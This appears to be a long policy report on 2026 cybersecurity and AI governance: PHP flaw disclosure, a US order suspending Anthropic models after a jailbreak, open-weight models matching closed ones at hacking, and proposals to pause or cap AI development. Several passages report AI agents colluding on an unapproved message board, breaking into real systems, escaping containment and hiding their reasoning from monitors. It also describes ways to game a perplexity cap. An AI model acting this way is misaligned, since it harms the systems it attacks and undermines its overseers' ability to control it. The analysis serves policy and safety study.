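The difficulty of writing an exploit may not protect unpatched servers for long. Trail of Bits, another firm that audited PHP, says it has a "production-grade" exploit that works against ordinary configurations under load, but it has not released it. If that is accurate, these servers are protected only because few people can write such an exploit and those who have are withholding it. Publishing it now would help attackers far more than defenders, who already have the patch and don't need more proof that the flaw is real.

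The publicity prompted attackers and amateurs to work on the flaw, and it forced some websites offline for hours, which might not have happened if the release had gone to plan. It also led a great many administrators to install a patch within days that they might otherwise have left for a month. A quieter release would probably have drawn fewer attempts to exploit the flaw, but it would also have left more servers open to whoever succeeded. Nobody has figures that separate these effects. The long list of unmaintained servers suggests that even front-page warnings don't reach everyone.

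The quiet outcome also doesn't prove that organizations were foolish to go offline. On October 21 they knew that a stranger might be able to take over their servers, but not how hard the attack would be. Switching off a website for a few hours protects it completely until the patch arrives, though the interruption does more harm to a hospital's booking system than to a museum's home page.

### A flaw published without a patch

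On October 23, two days after the emergency release, PHP disclosed a related flaw that it had not yet patched. It advised people to switch off one setting until the next regular release. The October 21 advisory had already recommended the same change, so anyone who had followed it needed to do nothing more. The patch came on November 19, 27 days after the disclosure, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

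Attackers therefore knew about this flaw for almost four weeks before a patch existed, but no large attack using it has come to light. The embargo on PHP2Shell was supposed to prevent this kind of early exposure. The two flaws are only partly comparable, though. Dusch called this one minor and said it required very particular conditions, and anyone could block it by changing a setting. Publishing a flaw before a patch exists is much less dangerous when users can protect themselves another way the same day.

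PHP probably could not have handled PHP2Shell like this in August. The flaw affected servers with default settings, and researchers were still finding new ways to reach it on September 18, so a warning about one setting might have given people false confidence. Secrecy was also less useful in October, because OffSeq had recorded attempts to attack the same feature since the day the patches came out, and much of the security industry was searching PHP's code.

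The November 19 release fixed seven critical flaws. One was a gap that the October fix for PHP2Shell had left open, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Dusch had warned that missing a single place would be a problem. The full repair took 100 days from Calif's report, ten days longer than the deadline that Anand considers far too long.

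## Government limits on release and the spread of open-weight models

In June 2026 the US government began deciding which AI models the public could use. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Most customers waited 18 days to get them back, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

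### The export rules behind the order

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer in California can also count as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license for a particular export.

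The deemed-export rule probably does not cover a chatbot. A user of Fable 5 receives answers, but the model's weights stay on a server. Under a 2016 Commerce Department rule, potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could argue that foreign companies copy American models by training their own on the answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can also work backwards from a compiled program to its source code.

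The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such letters, unlike export licenses, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

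### What the jailbreak revealed

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when given the same tasks. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help from another model without a jailbreak.

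Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's assessment, which is not public. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such evaluations. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

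The government had a reasonable argument for acting fast. On June 12 nobody could be sure how far the technique would go, and after finding a minor flaw it might produce a serious exploit within days. Switching off a hosted model is also reversible. This would justify a pause of a few days, long enough to repeat the tasks on older models. It is harder to see why the pause lasted more than two weeks, or why the government singled out Fable 5 when British testers had found a much broader jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April.

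The Center for American Progress, a liberal research and advocacy group, suggests in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that one reason to be suspicious of the order is that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. The center concedes that the order may still have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic doesn't object to the power itself, and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

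### Who lost access

There is no public evidence that the order stopped an attack. Anyone who wanted to find simple flaws could switch to another model, and Fable 5's safeguards already blocked most of the more dangerous requests.

The losses to defenders are easier to identify, though nobody seems to have measured them. Members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so members presumably still had Mythos Preview. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce restored access for a list of trusted organizations, including their foreign employees. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. Ordinary businesses had to find out whether their software used either of the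 blocked models, sometimes through another company's product, and switch if it did.

Some of the drawbacks continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It is more likely to affect a programmer fixing a flaw than one designing a web page.

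*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government also got concessions for lifting it. Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

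### A voluntary framework that the public can't read

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models, and to use a classified test of cyber skills to decide which models the framework covers. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Since the partners get the model before the public does, the public may wait longer than 30 days.

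The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want this to become standard practice. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

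When a congressman asked Kessler how to make the next company come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. That conclusion has merit, because a company that expects an export order if it declines is not really free to decline. But two cases in one month are limited evidence, and OpenAI's delay lasted only 12 days.

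The administration finished the framework around the start of August and has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. On October 30 the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited exemptions that protect classified information, information covered by other secrecy laws, and internal deliberations.

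In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the AI review framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI, which relies on companies for access to their models. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published.

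Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and escape review. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on how long a review may last, who counts as a trusted partner or how a company can appeal, and publishing them wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats rival companies alike. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the opposition.

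### How to measure the lag

A government can delay the release of an American company's model, but the delay protects the public only until someone else offers the same capability. Once a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, no company or government can control who uses it.

Researchers estimate how long this takes by giving open and closed models the same tests. They find the closed model whose results an open one matches and count the months between the two release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this calculation for two Chinese models in July 2026. One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The other was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview.

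Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate based on the institute's index of cyber tests. The last row of the table comes from AISI's December test.

| Open-weight model | Test | Matching closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
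| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, index of cyber tests | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI, three new networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4½ months, or 5 to the published weights |

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. This range applies only to the best open model. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the leading models even then. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

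An estimate like this describes only past progress. When GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, Mythos Preview had already been out for two months and was far ahead of both. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make a similar jump. The count also starts when a company announces a model, so it leaves out any time the company had the model before then.

Open models seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026. In July, US and British testers tried Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. NIST reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

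The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. If a company trains its model partly on Claude's answers, and Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, the copy won't learn much about hacking. This is a hypothesis about Moonshot's training, which outsiders can't inspect. If it is correct, restricting a model both keeps it from attackers and slows down companies that would otherwise copy it.

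### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's new simulated networks.

"Doing Life" imitates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the weaker ways of logging in are disabled (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Both models had the same standard hacking tools and no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, but used Kimi as Moonshot offered it.

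Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither could break into the most difficult network, "Zero Energy", although two newer OpenAI models have, according to Martin's (2026) *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

Each model made only ten attempts at "Doing Life", so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% for Kimi and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. One model could be considerably better than the other without the test showing it. The test does show that a model anyone can download sometimes completes such an attack without human help.

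AISI put the cost of a successful attack at about $42. If that figure leaves out failed attempts, a criminal would spend about $140 on computing per success, which is still very little.

As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks. The results also don't directly measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro writes exploits for unknown flaws. That was the skill that worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 lacked it in July. AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service, so the comparison assumes that the downloadable version is equally capable.

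Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. Similar filtering has made models worse at dangerous biology, but Kimi still matched Mythos 5. The cut may have been too small, or hacking skill may come mostly from general coding ability, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. A developer can't filter out coding ability and still sell a good programming model.

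Mythos 5 did only modestly better on cyber tests than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. So for attacks on small networks, Anthropic's head start over users of open models lasted at most seven or eight months. At the start of November, open-source maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### The argument over open weights

AISI uses open-weight models in its own safety research and acknowledges their benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to another company, and a business can adapt one to an unusual task. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which they can't do with a closed model.

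Another advantage of open-weight models is that they weaken the power of a government, or of a few companies, to decide who may use AI. In June, Fable 5's customers lost their model in an evening because of an order that concerned neither them nor their work. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own servers would not have been affected, wherever its employees were born.

Open-weight models also help defenders who lack approved access to restricted models. A regional bank that can't get into Project Glasswing can scan its own code with an open model, without a classifier blocking the request. Price matters too, especially to volunteers. On AISI's simulated networks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model was the weakest.

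All of this applies equally to attackers. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because anyone with the weights can usually undo that training. AISI's testers often didn't need to undo it, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and complied when asked again, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none.

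Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early autumn that the fears were exaggerated. He thought the world would have been more or less fine if someone had published Mythos's weights in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had changed.

PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws followed, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software. He still expected people to cope, if imperfectly, and thought open models gave some balance between attackers and defenders.

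Black October is weak evidence against his view, since the PHP2Shell reports came largely from audits connected with OpenAI, not from criminals with open models. The timing of his own test is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, or roughly where they were in February or March, before Mythos Preview. If so, a quiet month after its release is little evidence of what would have happened with Mythos. A better test began in November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, but a few weeks is too short a time to judge the result.

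Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He points out that finding the flaw is only one step, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. But criminals lure people to websites every day, and the model did the part that used to require an expert.

Publishing a model's weights some time after the hosted version could help, because outsiders could test the model while the developer can still change its plans. Moonshot left such a gap, but AISI published its results only after the weights had been released. The next developer could agree to wait for such a test, but nothing requires it to, and a company competing on openness loses customers with every month of delay.

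### Chinese models and export rules

Export law is least effective against models with published weights. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A hosted model has something like one because its developer can cut off access, as Anthropic had done worldwide by midnight on June 12. Published weights have no such chokepoint, and US rules also exempt software that is already widely available. The government could therefore shut down a hosted model with strong safeguards but would struggle to do the same to an open-weight model with none. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still help at the right chokepoints but cannot recall weights a developer has already published.

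The strongest open models now come from China, which worries some American politicians for a different reason. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. The chairs warned that replacing these models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models. This might reduce dependence on China, but it would not slow an attacker, who can download Kimi regardless of what federal contractors use.

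China could do more to lengthen the lag by stopping its companies from publishing weights, but it has shown little sign of wanting to. On October 16 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which would still give Beijing a say over future models. The draft also would not restrict foreigners from using Chinese models through a website or an app, the kind of access that the US order cut off.

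## Proposals to pause or cap frontier development

Employees and contractors can still use a withheld model, thieves can try to steal it, and the developer can lose control of it during tests. A pause would act earlier, by delaying the model's creation. This difference mattered in practice in the summer of 2026, when models under test, including unreleased and restricted ones, broke into other organizations' computers.

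In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real.

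Keeping these models from the public could not have prevented the break-ins. Never training them would have prevented the break-ins, but so would a properly isolated test network, which costs much less. The incidents support a pause only if laboratories keep failing to contain their models, and there is some sign that they do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment.

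### Four proposals

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. In November 2025, MIRI, which had stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, drafted an international agreement. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed its own limits.

| | What would stop | Who decides | What would end it | How others would check |
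|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories did not act | At least six months would have to pass | Publicly, by an unspecified method |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Large training runs and dangerous AI research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Development could continue without the risks of superintelligence | Tracking of chips and inspection of their use |
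| OpenAI's limits, 2026 | Progress past an agreed threshold | AI laboratories together | Proof of sufficient safeguards, at each threshold | Not stated |

The pause letter appeared eight days after GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what should be paused. Musk announced his own AI company in July.

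Altman had a point, because a developer can't be sure before training a system that it will be more powerful than GPT-4. No clearly stronger model went on sale in the next six months anyway, so an outsider could hardly have told a pause from ordinary preparation. Governments became more active. That November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and founded the institute now called AISI. The letter may have contributed to this, but ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians.

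The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. Its signatories range from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement doesn't specify how close to superintelligence a laboratory may go. Scientists may also find it hard to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it. They could test their safety methods on weaker systems, but would have to assume that the methods keep working on stronger ones. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this kind of generalization the fundamental challenge of making AI adopt human values.

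### MIRI's limits on chips and research

MIRI's draft gives the most detailed account of how governments would enforce a halt. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the limit.

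Better training methods would weaken this protection. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. After four years at that rate, 10^24 calculations would achieve what originally took about 80 times as many. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

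Researchers could not publish such work because they could not legally do it. No company has attempted to withhold research on this scale. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have little to inspect if two people worked out a better training method on a whiteboard. Governments would also have to decide which safety research helps too much with capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan found this hard to judge for interpretability, even without legal penalties for mistakes.

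### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But it proposes that laboratories agree on thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind.

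As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary by Downes (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is true for now, but laboratories could still turn it into a real limit by agreeing on a number and an inspector.

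### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gave the three words that actually followed probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this result, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. For N words, the formula is

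perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which would be 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Since a lower score means a better model, a cap on capability would forbid models that score below a certain number.

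In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores to encourage other laboratories to publish theirs, although the scores show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

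The scores have been falling much faster since early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates the fall at about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so laboratories would have to agree on a limit quickly for it to matter. However, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error behind the acceleration, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

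### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. Such forecasts would help with the problem Altman saw in the pause letter, but Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit.

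Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives Kaplan's examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 and GPT-4o had roughly the same loss but differed by 22 points in capability.

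Developers could also deliberately worsen a model's perplexity score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could use a subtler one. For example, a developer could train a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 to give a probability of one in 500 million to a word that makes up 1% of the test text. Each appearance of that word would then add about 20 to the total before averaging. The log-perplexity would rise to about 0.95, worse than GPT-4's, though the model may have lost little real ability. Kaplan thinks companies could evade the limit in such ways with almost no downside.

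He also worries that a cap would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence on how much progress would continue under a cap. It compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and found that their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a year under a cap would still bring about six months of ordinary progress. Ivanov is not sure that closed models would, especially since a cap would give companies a reason to work harder on the later stages of training.

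Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements and had acknowledged that it doesn't capture the effects of later training. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still think even a simple perplexity limit would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party enforced it. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to find abilities the company had hidden.

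### Who would set the limit

Governments may limit frontier development themselves rather than leave it to the companies. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI's proposal leaves out these enforcement measures.

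Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. At the 2026 rate, log-perplexity would fall by about 0.23 in that time, as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematical results. The trend may not last that long, and a regulator needs time to hire people who understand the models. Still, a law aimed at the next generation of models might first apply to the generation after that.

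Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants Congress to act. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's principles for legislation include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI.

Companies that call for a slowdown may have mixed motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit that keeps every company near its current position is most attractive to the leading company. Such a limit could still be worthwhile, but this is a good reason to have someone other than the leading company set it and to let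 smaller companies see how it is set.

### What extra time would be good for

Supporters of a pause hope defenders would use it to catch up. At their recent rate, open-source maintainers would clear only about an eighth of their backlog of bug reports from Anthropic in six months. A short pause would help far more if AI companies lent maintainers the engineers and computing power that would otherwise go into training the next model.

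Attackers would also still have the models that already exist. A pause would be valuable because it would keep their tools from improving, but only if the makers of open-weight models paused too.

The argument about safeguards is stronger. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

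Researchers can check whether monitoring is getting worse by training models to misbehave in known ways and measuring how much of the misbehavior monitors catch in each generation. Any claim that a pause would close the gap is a forecast. A laboratory that pauses could make the forecast less speculative by publishing what its monitors caught before and after the pause.

### If only some developers stop

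In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, held a debate on whether to pause frontier AI development. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a realistic pause would not cover every country. She expected research to move to places with weaker rules, and the most careful developers to lose their influence over the technology.

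This objection has become more serious since then. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are only four to seven months behind on most cyber tests, so a six-month pause by American companies alone could use up most of their lead. Some of the lead might remain, because Chinese companies that train their models partly on American models' answers might slow down too. Only the companies have the data to determine how much Chinese developers depend on those answers.

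David Manheim, a policy researcher, favored an international moratorium over a pause by a few companies. MIRI's draft likewise includes China from the start. Inspectors could check whether China had moved its chips into monitored buildings, but nobody can know in advance whether China and the United States would sign, or what they would do if one suspected the other of cheating.

A lead is also of little value if the developer never uses it. In *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers wait until models are close to dangerous, then pause and use their lead to work on safety. This would give researchers the most relevant models to study. But the developers would have to recognize the right moment and know how far behind their rivals were. In 2019, laboratories could not find out how close others were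 to copying GPT-2.

OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for the others. Altman and Brockman say it came "at a real competitive cost", but a company that wants shared limits has a reason to emphasize this. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared standards. A regulator could encourage these slowdowns by making sure a company that stops after an accident doesn't lose government contracts to one that hides its accidents.

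### When progress resumes

Belrose also warned that chip factories would keep adding to the supply of computing power during a pause and researchers would keep having ideas, so a company could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. Years of progress might then arrive in a few months, giving people little time to notice problems in one model before the next appeared.

Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year. Governments stop all progress for a year, and the leading company then returns to its old path within three months. It gains 12.5 points in those three months, five times the usual speed. No level of capability arrives earlier than it would have without the pause, and most of those reached during the catch-up arrive later. Someone who mainly wants time to prepare for a given level should therefore still prefer the pause, though someone who thinks society learns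 mainly by dealing with one model at a time might not.

Larsen and colleagues accept that OpenAI's proposal would let unused training methods build up, and that thieves or leaks could spread them. They would therefore limit research on such methods too. They also argue that a cap is harmful overall only if the later jump in capabilities does enough damage to outweigh the benefit of the delay. Governments could raise a cap gradually, or keep it. They note that almost every way of slowing AI has the drawback of a later jump, including delays in releasing finished models. Users who wait a year for a model may receive two generations of progress at once.

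Researchers could partly estimate how fast a company would catch up by studying earlier delays, such as those caused by chip shortages, but a worldwide pause followed by a sudden release of computing power has no close precedent. Arguments about the size of the jump therefore all rely on models like the one above, with better numbers.

### Work that needs stronger models

Belrose thought that alignment researchers had made little progress when they had no powerful models to study, and that a pause would put them back in a similar position. Pachocki, who works at an AI laboratory, gives this view some support. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed alongside early AI assistants, and researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason at length.

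A pause today would leave researchers less restricted than they were in those early years, because they would still have the models of 2026. They understand these systems poorly, so they would not run out of things to study in six months, though they might in ten years. Laboratories could measure the benefit of stronger models to safety research by giving one team an older model and a similar team a newer one, then comparing what they discover.

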